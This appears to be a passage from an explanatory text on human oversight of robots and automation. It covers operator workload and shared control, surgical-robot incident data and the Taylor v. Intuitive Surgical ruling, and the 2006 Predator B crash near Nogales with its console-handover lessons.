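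On a building site where every target was either clear or three-quarters hidden, the two modes would succeed equally often if about 26 per cent of the targets were hidden. Above that share, the semi-autonomous mode would drill more good holes, but each would take more than twice as long and need an operator. The best degree of autonomy depends on the site as well as the robot, so someone has to judge the site before work starts. If a manager chooses the automatic mode for a badly lit wall, the error lies in that decision, which is made before an operator uses the controls.

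Chen and colleagues also measured the operator's share of the work, defined as the fraction of steps the operator did. In the main drilling test, the operator did three of the five steps, a share of 0.6. A separate test kept the same share but had the operator do the fine alignment and the robot withdraw the drill. Success fell from 82 to 72 per cent, and the average tilt of the holes rose from 2.2 to 12.2 degrees. The rules for recovering from mistakes also differed between the two tests, so reassigning the steps may not explain all of the difference. It very likely explains the greater tilt, since the average tilt in the undisturbed tests was no more than about 3 degrees whenever the robot did the aligning. Like a single level of automation, the operator's share does not show who did which step.

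The operator could take control at any time by squeezing a button. The software gave priority first to an emergency stop, then to limits on force and workspace, then to the operator's commands, and last to the robot's own program, so the operator could not have exceeded a limit even if it had been set wrongly. In two semi-autonomous drilling attempts, the arm reached its force limit and pulled back, and the operator then recovered the task.

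In drilling, the only task these scores cover, workload fell from 61.7 out of 100 in teleoperation to 32.9 in the semi-autonomous mode, on the same NASA questionnaire that Kaber, Onal and Endsley used. The automatic mode has no score because it had no operator, so the tests did not measure how tiring it is to supervise a robot that does everything itself.

For the same reason, the study did not test the kind of unexpected failure that matters for the out-of-the-loop problem. The disturbances disrupted the robot's perception, but no operator had spent an hour watching a reliable robot before they began. Semi-autonomous operators were already working on the task, and nobody could intervene in the automatic mode. Chen and colleagues also did not measure situation awareness. Their results are good evidence that a person who stays involved can make up for a robot's poor perception, but not evidence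 about how a person performs when they have to step in suddenly.

### Feeling less loaded

A lower score on a workload questionnaire invites the conclusion that operators have attention to spare for monitoring. Pan, Eden and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of Shared Control on Cognitive Load and Trust in Teleoperated Trajectory Tracking*, give a reason for doubt. They had 24 people guide a robot arm in the next room along a curved path for ten seconds at a time. This was shared control, with the computer blending two commands:

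command = γ · robot + (1 − γ) · hand

Here γ is the robot's share of control. Pan and colleagues compared shares of 0.2 and 0.8. While steering, the participants also tapped a rhythm from memory on a keyboard. If steering takes less attention, the tapping should become more regular. An eye tracker recorded changes in their pupil size, another sign of mental effort.

When the robot did more of the work, participants reported less workload and more trust in it. The average distance from the path fell from 2.16 to 0.83 centimetres. But neither the tapping nor the pupil measurements showed a clear change. The timing error on the short beats fell from 7.5 to 5.5 per cent, but people varied so much that this difference could easily be due to chance. A real effect may have been too small to detect with 24 people, so the experiment does not prove that the load stayed the same. Still, the questionnaire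 alone cannot establish that operators had more attention to spare.

The robot's own command followed the path exactly, so any error in the blended command came from the operator's hand, reduced to 80 per cent in one condition and 20 per cent in the other. Working backwards suggests that the hand was about 2.7 centimetres off the path when the robot's share was small and about 4.2 centimetres off when it was large. Some of the difference may be lag in the arm. The rest would mean that people steered less carefully when the robot corrected more of their error, and Pan and colleagues mention earlier findings that automation can reduce the effort people make. If the robot's contribution suddenly stopped, the arm would follow the operator's less accurate steering.

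Pan and colleagues' robot was always accurate, so trusting it more was reasonable. They call for tests with imperfect robots, where the same trust could lead an operator to overlook an error.

### Professional operators and rare faults

Laboratory experiments can change the automation while holding the task constant, which accident investigators cannot do. They are good at showing the direction of an effect but less reliable for estimating its size for trained operators in a nuclear plant. One study of such operators found no sign of the expected harm.

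In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested licensed nuclear crews in a full-scale control room simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures with different amounts of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more automation, and their performance during a failure did not get worse. Jamieson and Skraaning advised designers to be cautious about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

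Wickens and colleagues objected that the computer support never failed. The fault was in a plant valve, the kind of problem the support system was meant to help with. They also pointed out that in the awareness test, operators had to say which readings were important, which a well-trained operator knows anyway, instead of what the readings currently were. Eight crews in each condition might be too few to reveal a difference. When asked directly, the crews reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation.

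The first objection is the strongest, but it also limits what the lumberjack effect can explain. In the storeroom, a supervised robot can fail because a container cracks or because its software mistakes a rim for a handle. Good automation can help an operator deal with a cracked container, and the nuclear crews' results are encouraging on that point. The evidence on software mistakes still comes mostly from students. Wickens and colleagues themselves regard the question of complex workplaces as open.

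Tests on students also cannot show the slowest part of the out-of-the-loop problem, the gradual loss of manual skill, because a person who learned a task that morning has no old skill to lose. Bainbridge worried that the first automated plants were relying on people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would never acquire those skills. Researchers would have to follow operators for years to observe these changes.

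Rare faults are also difficult to study because they may not appear even in hundreds of trials. Chen and colleagues recorded no unintended collisions, including in the 900 attempts of their main tests. If the chance of a collision is p, the probability of seeing none in 900 independent attempts is (1 − p)⁹⁰⁰, which falls below 5 per cent only when p is greater than about 1 in 300. A robot that collided once in 300 operations could therefore plausibly have passed these tests, and at 100 operations a day it would hit something every three days on average.

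When experimenters produce faults on purpose, the faults are no longer rare. After the first one, participants expect another and watch more closely than an operator who has seen nothing go wrong for a year. Simulator training is also limited, because instructors can rehearse only faults that someone has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommended teaching operators general strategies for unfamiliar problems. She also noted that the most successful automation, which needs human intervention least often, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

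## Surgical robots: the surgeon in manual control

In most robotic surgery, the surgeon controls the robot manually. In the da Vinci system, the best-known example, the surgeon sits at a console a few metres from the patient and looks at a magnified three-dimensional picture from a camera inside the body. As the surgeon moves two hand controls, the robot's arms move small instruments inserted through incisions in the skin. An assistant at the operating table changes the instruments. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first cleared the system for certain operations in 2000.

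### From hand to instrument

Software scales down the surgeon's movements before they reach the instruments, for example to a third of their size, using the kind of formula given in the first section.

The software also filters out tremor. A simple filter multiplies a movement that repeats f times a second by

gain = 1 / √(1 + (f / f_c)²)

where f_c is a cut-off frequency that the designer chooses. Hand tremor repeats about 10 times a second, while deliberate movements are much slower. With a cut-off of 2 per second, a movement that repeats every two seconds keeps 97 per cent of its size, but tremor keeps only 20 per cent. After scaling by one third, a tremor of 1 millimetre in the hand is less than 0.07 millimetres at the instrument. The filter also delays slow movements by about 0.08 seconds, and a lower cut-off would delay them more, so the designer has to compromise.

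Interlocks stop the robot when it detects an internal fault. The preprint of *Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (Alemzadeh, Iyer and colleagues, 2015) lists the error codes that appear most often in US incident reports. The most common of these codes concern the arm's joints. Two sensors measure the angle of each joint, and if their readings differ by more than a set tolerance, the robot stops until the staff reset it. After some other faults, such as a wrong motor voltage, the team has to finish the operation without the robot. Stopping a robot arm in a storeroom usually makes the people nearby safer, but when one stops during surgery, the patient is still anaesthetised with open incisions and someone has to complete the operation.

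This is still manual control because the software never chooses where an instrument should go, and the instruments stop when the surgeon's hands stop. *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) explains that the FDA prefers the term "robotically-assisted surgical devices" because it considers the systems it has cleared to have no autonomy. Under that definition, the surgeon is entirely responsible for the safety of the procedure. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition under which such a device takes over "some degree of control heretofore reserved for the surgeon".

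Both descriptions fit the da Vinci to some extent, since a tremor filter removes part of the surgeon's hand movement. Whether the software interprets the patient's anatomy and acts on the result matters more for responsibility. A barrier that kept the instruments away from an artery would do this, and would turn manual control into shared control.

The surgeon relies on the machine more for perception than for steering. The camera shows a small area, where the surgeon can easily become disoriented, and it does not show the arms moving outside the patient. The da Vinci gave the surgeon no sense of force until a model released in 2024. The preprint describes blood vessels that tore because the surgeon could not feel how hard the instrument was pulling.

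### US incident reports from 2000 to 2013

*Adverse Events in Robotic Surgery* (2016) is the largest study of what goes wrong, but it is now mainly of historical interest. Alemzadeh, Raman and colleagues searched the FDA's public database of medical device incidents for 2000 to 2013 and found 10,624 reports about surgical robots, including reports of 144 deaths, 1,391 injuries and 8,061 device malfunctions. Surgeons in the United States performed about 1.75 million robotic operations in that period.

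The table lists the main faults. A report can appear in more than one row. About half of all reports concerned other problems, such as damaged cables.

| Fault | Reports | With injury | With death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken or burnt pieces fell into the patient | 1,557 | 119 | 1 |
| Sparks, or burns and holes in an instrument's cover | 1,111 | 193 | 0 |
| Unintended operation of an instrument | 1,078 | 52 | 2 |
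| System errors | 536 | 23 | 1 |
| Loss or blurring of the picture | 275 | 18 | 0 |

The "unintended operation" category includes instruments that failed to work or that the system did not recognise, as well as arms that moved by themselves. Reported system errors seldom injured anyone directly, but in 62 per cent of them the surgeons switched to a method without the robot.

Only 5 of the 144 death reports mentioned a malfunction. Alemzadeh and colleagues read the 86 death reports filed before 2013 and found that half attributed the death to the inherent risks of surgery, 12 per cent to the patient's health and 7 per cent to mistakes by the surgeon or staff. The remaining 31 per cent gave too little information to identify a cause.

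These figures cannot show how dangerous the robots were. Manufacturers and distributors, who have a legal duty to report, filed 98 per cent of the reports, and the other 2 per cent were voluntary. Most of the evidence therefore came from companies with an interest in the outcome. A surgeon's mistake with a working robot was also less likely to reach a database about devices.

The number of operations is uncertain too. For 2004 to 2009, the researchers estimated it by measuring bar charts in the manufacturer's presentations to investors. When sources disagreed, they used the higher number to keep their estimated rates low. They estimated 83 injuries and deaths per 100,000 operations, and fewer than 5 malfunctions per 1,000. Studies by individual hospitals found about 30 malfunctions per 1,000.

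Trends are equally hard to interpret, because the manufacturer changed its reporting practice in 2012, and press coverage and lawsuits prompted more reports. The number of reports each year rose about 32-fold between 2006 and 2013, while the number of operations rose 10-fold. The rate of injuries and deaths per operation stayed roughly constant from 2007.

No later count has the same scope. In *Medicolegal aspects of robotic-assisted surgery*, Keenan, Kavanagh and colleagues (2026) still call the 2000–2013 data the most comprehensive, but they convert those data into hourly rates incorrectly. They give 8.3 injuries and deaths per 1,000 hours at the console, whereas 83 per 100,000 operations of 2.5 hours each is about 0.3 per 1,000 hours.

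*Research on adverse event classification algorithm of da Vinci surgical robot* uses 4,568 reports from 2013 to 2023 to train software to sort such reports. Of these, 2,084 describe harm to a patient. The collection must be incomplete, because Alemzadeh and colleagues counted more than 5,000 reports in 2013 alone. *Adverse events associated with robotic-assistance in total hip arthroplasty* (Graefe, Kirchner and colleagues, 2024) lists 546 events from 2017 to 2021 involving robots that assist in hip replacement, and 56 per cent of them were hardware failures during surgery. These newer figures cannot show whether robotic surgery has become safer.

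### Machine, surgeon, team or training

Court records suggest a different pattern of error from the FDA's database. Keenan and colleagues summarise 61 US malpractice cases from 2006 to 2021. Most concerned human error, and the most common allegation was negligent surgery. The two sources do not necessarily conflict, because malpractice suits concern what a doctor or hospital did, while the database collects reports of problems with devices. An investigator who relied on only one source would tend to find the kind of error it covers.

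Even under manual control, a wrong movement may not come from the surgeon's hand. In a heart bypass operation reported in 2010, the surgeon moved the hand control and the instrument seemed to stick. It then jumped forward, which the surgeon had not ordered, and punctured an artery. The company replaced part of the robot's arm. In a gallbladder operation that Keenan and colleagues describe, an arm moved spontaneously and cut the patient's liver. The claim alleged both a malfunction and improper use, and the parties settled for $700,000.

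Staff can also make errors at the operating table, such as connecting a cable wrongly, choosing the wrong setting for an electrical cutting tool or placing an incision badly. In one prostate operation, the patient's position on the steeply tilted table caused a crush injury and lasting pain, and the case settled for $950,000. In another case, a patient died from an undetected bowel leak after a hysterectomy, and the verdict assigned 40 per cent of the responsibility to the surgeon, 40 per cent to a staffing agency and 20 per cent to the hospital.

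Several errors often combine. In one report that Alemzadeh and colleagues examined, an electronic part failed and the robot could not recover. The team had too little training for such a failure, and the surgeon chose to continue with someone holding the camera by hand instead of switching to another method. The operation became very long, the gas that held the patient's abdomen open escaped, and the patient was injured. Replacing the part would have prevented this accident, but rehearsing the failure as a team might have prevented it too.

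### *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical*

*Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, a Washington State Supreme Court case with an opinion by Justice Owens (2017), shows how far back the search for responsibility can go even when a surgeon made every movement.

In September 2008, a surgeon at Harrison Medical Center used a da Vinci robot to remove Fred Taylor's cancerous prostate. The surgeon had 15 years of experience with open prostate surgery and had done 80 to 100 such operations. He had done two with the robot, both under an experienced colleague's supervision. Taylor's was the first he did unsupervised. Experts later testified that a surgeon becomes confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations.

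Intuitive Surgical, the manufacturer, advised surgeons to begin with simple cases. It recommended choosing patients with a body mass index below 30 and no earlier lower abdominal surgery, and tilting the patient steeply head-down. Taylor's index was 39, and he had had three lower abdominal operations. Because of Taylor's weight, the surgeon did not use the steep tilt.

During the operation the surgeon discovered a tear in the wall of Taylor's rectum. He switched to open surgery, and a colleague repaired the tear. Taylor suffered respiratory failure, kidney failure and an infection, and afterwards he was incontinent and could not walk unaided. He died about four years later, and a doctor testified that the complications had hastened his death.

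Taylor sued the surgeon, the surgeon's partner, their practice, the hospital and Intuitive. All except Intuitive settled before trial for undisclosed amounts, according to the Associated Press (2017). The trial judge dismissed several claims, including one that the robot was defective, and left the jury to decide only whether Intuitive had given adequate warnings. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning the surgeon. Taylor's widow appealed, arguing that the judge should have told the jury that Intuitive also had a duty to warn the hospital.

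Intuitive relied on the "learned intermediary" doctrine, which lets the maker of a medical product fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor, who knows both the product and the patient. The Supreme Court rejected the argument by six votes to three. Owens reasoned that a doctor passes on warnings to patients but has no such role between a manufacturer and a hospital. The hospital owned the robot and decided which surgeons could use it, so it needed to know the risks to set its requirements. Owens added that an aircraft manufacturer would not give the manual only to the pilots.

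The court ordered a new trial and held that strict liability applied to the warnings, so the new jury would decide whether they were adequate, regardless of how careful Intuitive had been. The jury could still consider whether the surgeon's negligence had broken the causal link between any missing warning and the injury. The ruling therefore gave Intuitive another duty but did not decide whether it was liable for Taylor's injuries.

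*Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers’ Duty to Warn* (Miller, 2017) calls the decision an unwarranted expansion of the law. The state's hospital association had also supported Intuitive, arguing that a hospital is not in the best position to choose a patient's procedure. That is true for an individual patient, but a hospital can set rules for all its surgeons.

It is harder to say whether a warning to the hospital would have changed anything. Harrison required two supervised operations, the same number as Intuitive's training. Two other hospitals in the state required three and four, but under either rule the surgeon would still have been a beginner when he first operated alone. Barring beginners from operating on patients like Taylor would have been a more useful response to the warnings, and the hospital could have done so without requiring more supervised operations.

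The surgeon perceived, decided and acted, which answers three of the five questions from the first section. The fourth question is who could have intervened. The hospital and the manufacturer could do little once the operation had begun. Weeks earlier, however, the hospital could have withheld permission, and the manufacturer could have made sure that the hospital had a reason to do so. The fifth question is who was held responsible. The surgeon and the hospital both paid under the settlements, but no court ruled on how much responsibility each bore.

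### Robots that carry out a plan

Lee and colleagues searched FDA records for surgical robots cleared between 2015 and 2023, including older models with new clearances. They found 49 and sorted them by level of autonomy.

| Level | Division of work | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The surgeon controls the robot continuously | 42 |
| 2 | The robot performs preprogrammed actions within one task | 4 |
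| 3 | The robot also generates a plan for the individual patient | 3 |
| 4 and 5 | The robot makes more of the decisions, up to full autonomy | 0 |

Seven robots therefore did some of the work by themselves, although the FDA held that none had autonomy. The three at level 3 milled bone for knee and hip implants, took samples from the prostate and harvested hair follicles. At levels 2 and 3, the surgeon still had to review what the robot proposed and decide whether to let it proceed.

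Only 19 of the 49 robots had clinical test data in their records, though these included all three at level 3. Manufacturers obtained clearance for 44 of the 49 by showing that the new robot was substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. Lee and colleagues warn that a much more complex robot could eventually come into use through a series of small changes, with each version similar enough to the last to be cleared.

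The surgeon's work changes with the bone-milling robot TSolution One. Its software designs a plan to fit the patient's anatomy, and the surgeon checks and approves it. Registration then matches the bone in the plan to the bone on the table. The robot mills the cavity for the implant while the surgeon watches the cutter and a monitor. Gumbs, Croner and Couffinhal (2026), in *Surgery 4.0*, place such robots at level 4 of another scale, so a level is hard to interpret without knowing which scale is used.

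Registration can be written as

p_robot = R · p_plan + t

where p_plan is a point on the planned bone, R is a rotation, t is a shift and p_robot is where the robot should cut. If R is wrong by one degree, a point 10 centimetres from the centre of rotation ends up about 1.7 millimetres out of place. The robot may then follow its path perfectly and still cut the wrong bone. In manual control, a surgeon who saw the tool in the wrong place would correct the next movement. Here nothing corrects the path unless the surgeon notices the error and stops the robot.

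A robot can follow a fixed plan when operating on bone because bone keeps its shape. Soft organs move and stretch when an instrument touches them, so a robot that operates on them autonomously has to keep adapting.

### The gallbladder experiments

*SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot trained by imitation to perform gallbladder surgery. According to heise online's *Surgical robot performs gallbladder surgery independently*, it was trained on 17 hours of video of researchers removing gallbladders from animal cadavers, with captions describing the steps. One part of the system chooses the next step and gives an instruction in words, and the other turns the instruction into movements. If a movement goes wrong, the first part can issue a correction.

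The researchers tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not encountered before, all outside a living body, and it succeeded on all eight without human help. Periop Leader (2025) reports that the task had 17 steps, including finding the ducts and arteries, placing clips and cutting, and that the robot was slower than a surgeon. Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder* reports that the robot still completed the task when the researchers changed its starting position and used dyes that looked like blood.

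This is a major advance on robots that repeat a fixed path. The ability to recover from errors matters greatly over 17 steps, because a robot that had a 99 per cent chance of completing each step and could not correct itself would finish the whole sequence only 84 per cent of the time. Eight successes are too few to establish the reliability that patients would need, since a robot with a true success rate of 69 per cent would still have about a 5 per cent chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The organs also did not bleed or move with a patient's breathing, and the task was only part of an operation.

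Researchers have since extended this approach. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (2026) tested robots trained by imitation on suture following, the task of managing the loose thread while a surgeon sews, and concluded that such help is feasible. Two projects from August 2026 address the shortage of training data. *SurgVIL* (2026) uses open-source surgical videos, and *Surgical WAM* (2026) aims to make learning possible with less data.

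### The surgeon as supervisor

As the robot does more of the cutting, the surgeon's main duties become checking the plan, confirming the registration and monitoring the work. The surgeon still chooses suitable patients and takes over when the robot fails. Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation*, expect the surgeon, the support staff and, through the robot, the manufacturer to share more of the work. With current robots, the surgeon still makes the final decisions, but Lee and colleagues doubt that this will be enough at higher levels of autonomy. The iRobotSurgeon survey asked the public whom they would hold responsible.

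Approving a plan is a reasonable basis for responsibility only if the surgeon can recognise a bad one. With bone milling, the surgeon can take as long as necessary to compare the plan with a scan before cutting starts. A robot like SRT-H has no complete plan to approve, because it chooses each movement as it goes. The surgeon could approve the next step, such as placing a clip on a duct, but would have to watch the robot to see exactly where the clip was going. The surgeon's responsibility would then depend largely on whether they could stop the robot in the second or two before the clip closed.

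A surgeon who mostly watches also faces the out-of-the-loop problem, and taking over may mean switching to open surgery on a patient who is already bleeding. Keenan and colleagues cite a recommendation that surgeons do 20 to 24 robotic operations a year to keep their permission to use the robot. That number is for operations that the surgeon performs. A hospital whose robots were more autonomous would have to decide how many operations its surgeons must still perform themselves.

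## The 2006 Predator B crash near Nogales, Arizona

At about 3:50 in the morning on 25 April 2006, a Predator B, an unmanned aircraft with a 66-foot wingspan, hit a desert hillside near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The engine had stopped 17 minutes earlier, when the pilot moved from one control console to another. The aircraft was patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection (CBP). General Atomics, the manufacturer, flew and maintained it under contract and employed the pilot. This was the first unmanned aircraft accident that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) records the times of some events to the second.

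### From lock-up to crash

The ground station, at Libby Army Airfield, had two almost identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew from the first and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a "condition lever", whose function depended on what the console was controlling.

| Lever position | On the console flying the aircraft | On the console operating the camera |
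|---|---|---|
| Forward | Lets fuel into the engine | Opens the iris |
| Middle | Cuts off the fuel | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to reduce drag | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever in the middle, which was harmless as long as the other console was flying the aircraft.

Before take-off, the first console had failed to connect to the aircraft. A technician swapped the main processor cards between the consoles, and both then worked. The accident pilot began a two-hour turn at the controls at 3:00. During that time, the first console's lower screen went blank and came back with frozen readings. The aircraft was still flying normally, with the autopilot holding its altitude, speed and heading.

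The pilot told the agent that he needed the second console, and the agent left the station. The pilot checked the ignition and the stability system but did not match the levers. He transferred control at 3:32:57. The data show the lever in the stop position a second later, and an engine-out warning appeared at 3:33:01.

The pilot noticed that the aircraft was losing altitude but did not know why. The second console's upper display did not show engine data, because a camera operator does not need it. The lower display showed the engine warning among several others, in no order of urgency. An alarm sounded, but every fault triggered the same tone, and the technician thought it meant the satellite link had dropped. According to the technician, the pilot said the second console had locked up too, although it had not. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to CBP concludes that a pilot who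 diagnosed the failure quickly should have been able to restart the engine.

Instead, the technician switched off the ground transmitter so that the aircraft would start its lost-link program, an automatic routine for flying without contact. The crew expected the aircraft to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a set route until contact returned, but it could not climb without an engine. To save battery power after the engine failed, the aircraft had shut down its satellite link, and the automatic ignition could not restart the engine without that link. The aircraft glided below the ground station's line of sight, and the crew never regained contact.

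An instructor arrived from a building across the airfield just after the transmitter shut off, looked at the console and saw that the controls were in the wrong positions. The recorded data had ended at 3:35:03, so the crew had about two minutes after the engine warning to notice the same thing.

### What the NTSB found

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the pilot's failure to use the checklist when switching consoles and the absence of a flight instructor from the ground station. It listed three contributing factors: the repeated lock-ups, General Atomics' inadequate maintenance procedures, and CBP's inadequate surveillance of the programme. The NTSB did not list the console's design as a cause or contributing factor, although its first recommendation to CBP was to have General Atomics change the system so that the engine could not stop by accident.

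The pilot did not fully follow the console checklist, which required him to match the levers before switching and to have a pilot in each seat. CBP expected the technician to act as co-pilot for the procedure. The pilot told investigators that he had been in a hurry.

That omission caused an engine failure because the station's design allowed the transfer even though the levers did not match. In July 2004 the crew of an Altair, a very similar General Atomics aircraft, had also cut off the fuel by switching positions, but they restarted the engine. The manufacturer therefore had almost two years' warning of this error.

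The pilot had to switch consoles because of a fault that maintenance had not resolved. A log in the ground station recorded 16 lock-ups since 12 December. CBP and General Atomics treated them as routine and restarted the equipment without finding the cause. The NTSB objected that swapping the processor cards might only have moved the fault to the backup console. Frequent lock-ups also gave pilots more chances to make a mistake when switching consoles, although not every lock-up required a switch in flight. If a pilot forgets the levers in one switch out of 50, the chance of at least one such slip in 16 switches is 1 − 0.98¹⁶, or about 28 per cent.

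The pilot should not have been flying without supervision. He had 519 hours on the Predator A, whose console has no condition lever, and only 27 on the Predator B. He had missed five training events, including the two on handover, one on the ground and one in the air. A CBP trainee had verbally approved him to fly, but only with an instructor in the station. Ten days after the crash, the Air Force official responsible for approving pilots turned him down because his training was incomplete.

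Federal rules on crew training and maintenance did not apply to government flights, so CBP had to supervise both itself. Its staff lacked the expertise to judge General Atomics' maintenance, and the agency had never required the company to do a full safety assessment of the aircraft.

### Is "pilot error" an adequate description?

In 2006 Flight International opened its report on the preliminary findings by attributing the crash to operator error. There is a good case for this. The instruction was clear and within reach, and following it would have kept the engine running. The frozen screen put the aircraft in no immediate danger, so the pilot could probably have waited for the instructor he had telephoned. He was experienced and held a flight instructor's certificate. He checked the first two items on the checklist, the ignition and the stability system, from memory, but skipped the three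 that involved matching levers.

The case against starts from the same omission but focuses on why it was easy to make and hard to notice. In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues (2008) applied a method that traces an accident back through supervision and management. They describe the pilot's state as "mode confusion", in which a person overlooks which mode a machine is in and is then surprised by its behavior. Of the 16 errors in their table, only two are things the pilot did during the switch. They argue that the console should have warned the pilot and blocked the transfer, since designers should expect mistakes.

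Counting 16 errors does not show how much each one mattered. Carrigan and colleagues cite the shortage of spare parts as evidence of CBP's poor oversight, but the NTSB said the shortage played no part in the accident. They also overstate their difference from the NTSB by suggesting that it missed the need for a systematic reliability analysis. In its letter to CBP, the NTSB criticised the lack of a safety assessment and asked for a safety plan.

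"Pilot error" accurately describes the last mistake before the engine stopped, but it does not adequately explain the crash. The Altair incident is the strongest evidence for this, because a replacement pilot would have had to use the same lever. The pilot still had a duty to use the checklist, and other people's failures do not excuse him. But his employer had put him at a console he was not fully trained to use, and the instructor's presence was supposed to make this acceptable.

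None of this settled who should pay for the crash. *Role of unmanned aircraft questioned*, a 2006 news report, quotes the head of the Border Patrol as saying that a replacement aircraft might depend on who was liable.

### Handover as a separate source of error

The engine at Nogales stopped because a lever position that was correct for the camera became a command to cut off the fuel when control passed to the second console. The autopilot was working correctly. An error in manual control is typically a wrong movement, and in supervisory control it is typically a badly chosen goal or a fault that the operator misses. The lever error fits neither description. It also differs from the out-of-the-loop problem, because a fully alert pilot who forgot the lever would have stopped the engine too.

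Brooks's software for robot arms removed such a mismatch gradually. Gradual correction works for a position, but an engine's fuel supply is either on or off, so the safer design is to block the transfer of control until the levers match.

In *Human Factors Implications of Unmanned Aircraft Accidents*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) from the month of the crash, Williams (2006) identifies the transfer of control between locations as one of three main flight-control problems with unmanned aircraft. Automation can create the same mismatch between lever and engine. In a 2023 accident that the U.S. Air Force investigated, an MQ-9, the military Predator B, had just touched down under manual control when it lost its link. The aircraft automatically went to full power to take off again, but the pilot's throttle lever stayed at idle and would not have matched the engine if the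 pilot had regained control at that moment.

At Nogales there were really two handovers, first between consoles and then from the pilot to the lost-link program. The crew made the second without knowing that the engine had stopped. Together they show what a receiving operator needs to know:

- Whether the transfer has taken effect and the new console is working. The pilot could not tell.
- What each control now does, and whether its position matches the command the vehicle is already following.
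- The vehicle's condition, including its engine, altitude and active autopilot modes.
- Which faults remain. The second console's satellite control was already out of order.
- What the vehicle will do if the link fails. An earlier pilot had set the first lost-link altitude to 9,000 feet, far below the authorised 15,000.
- How to reverse the transfer, and who else must know about it.

The Predator B's transponder, which reports its identity and altitude, had shut down with the engine. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) to the FAA explains that the controllers expected the aircraft to return to its airfield, as it had after earlier lost links. CBP had changed the route without telling them. The pilot reported the lost link at about 3:40 but did not say that the aircraft was descending out of its reserved airspace. For nearly three hours, the controllers did not know where it was.

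Remote drivers who take over robotaxis need much the same information, with less time to get it.

### What changed

The NTSB issued 22 recommendations, 17 to CBP and 5 to the FAA. It asked CBP for protection against accidental shutdown, distinct warnings in order of urgency, a way to restart the engine without a line-of-sight link, and power for the transponder after an engine failure. It also asked CBP to find the cause of the lock-ups, train pilots in emergency procedures, have a backup pilot available, and plan lost-link routes that ended where the aircraft could crash safely.

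After the accident, designers proposed a lock that would prevent a transfer of control while the levers were in different positions. The NTSB could not assess it in 2007 because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. Concannon and Worrells report in *Integrating Unmanned Aircraft Systems into the National Airspace System* that General Atomics later changed the software and hardware to eliminate accidental shutdowns. In 2012 they asked 39 crew members whether various measures were in place.

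| Measure | Agreed | Undecided | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protection against accidental engine shutdown | 34 | 2 | 3 |
| Engine restart without a link to the ground | 32 | 4 | 3 |
| Emergency training that ensures proficiency | 30 | 4 | 5 |
| Adequate visual warnings | 28 | 5 | 6 |
| Adequate steps to correct lock-ups | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| Backup pilot available | 26 | 10 | 3 |
| Adequate audible warnings | 24 | 7 | 8 |
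| Recording of telephone calls | 0 strongly, 4 in all | 11 | 24 |

These are opinions, not tests of the equipment, and Concannon worked for General Atomics, so the less favourable answers are especially interesting. More than half of the crew members disagreed that the station's controls and layout reflected modern human-factors engineering. A lock on one lever can prevent a repeat of the Nogales accident and still leave crews with a confusing console.

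### Manual and automatic landing

CBP later added automatic take-off and landing to its Predator Bs, according to Defense Daily's *CBP Upgrades Predator UAS Fleet With Automatic Takeoff And Landing Capability*. The upgrade would not have prevented the Nogales crash, which began in cruising flight, but military accident data give some idea of the benefits of automatic landing.

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) compared two US Army drones: the Hunter, which a pilot standing beside the runway landed by hand, and the Shadow, which landed automatically. When the Hunter flew towards the pilot, left and right on the controls were reversed from the pilot's point of view.

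| | Hunter | Shadow |
|---|---|---|
| Take-off | By hand | From a launcher |
| Landing | By hand | Automatic |
| Weight | 1,600 pounds | 330 pounds |
| Accidents | 32 | 24 |
| Accidents involving human factors | 15 (47%) | 5 (21%) |

In seven of the Hunter's 15 human-factors accidents, the outside pilot had difficulty landing, and in three more the outside pilot made errors at take-off. Without those ten accidents, human factors would account for 5 of the remaining 22, or 23 per cent, which is close to the Shadow's share. This suggests that hand-flown take-offs and landings explain most of the difference between the two aircraft's shares. Automation also brought failures, and Williams had to add a category for faults in the Shadow's landing system.

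These percentages are shares of accidents, not accident rates. An aircraft with a less reliable engine would have more mechanical accidents, and so a smaller share caused by human error, even if its pilots were no better. The Shadow was also smaller than the Hunter and took off by a different method. The U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety* reports that the Shadow's share of human error rose from 17 per cent in fiscal years 2016 to 2018 to 40 per cent in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, while flight hours fell. That change within one type of aircraft is almost as large as the gap between the Hunter and the Shadow, so crew practice is a serious alternative explanation.

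The dispute over the Air Force's Predators has similar problems. In 2009 John Young, the Pentagon's departing acquisition chief, criticised the Air Force for not giving them automatic landing. Route Fifty's *Control systems cited in unmanned aerial vehicle crashes* (2009) reports Pentagon figures showing that the Air Force had lost 65 of its 195 Predators in serious accidents. Human error caused 36 per cent of the losses, and 15 per cent of the accidents happened during landing. On those figures, even perfect automatic landing would have saved only about ten aircraft.

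Young contrasted this record with the Army's, but the two services differed in more than their landing equipment. According to The Register's *USAF slammed for pranging Predators on manual* (2009), the Air Force used officers trained on manned aircraft. One pilot at the runway handled take-off and landing, and another flew most of the mission by satellite from the United States. The Army used specialists without that training, who were in the same region as the aircraft. The Air Force's arrangement therefore needed extra handovers, and a simple comparison of the services cannot separate the effect of those handovers from the effect of manual landing.

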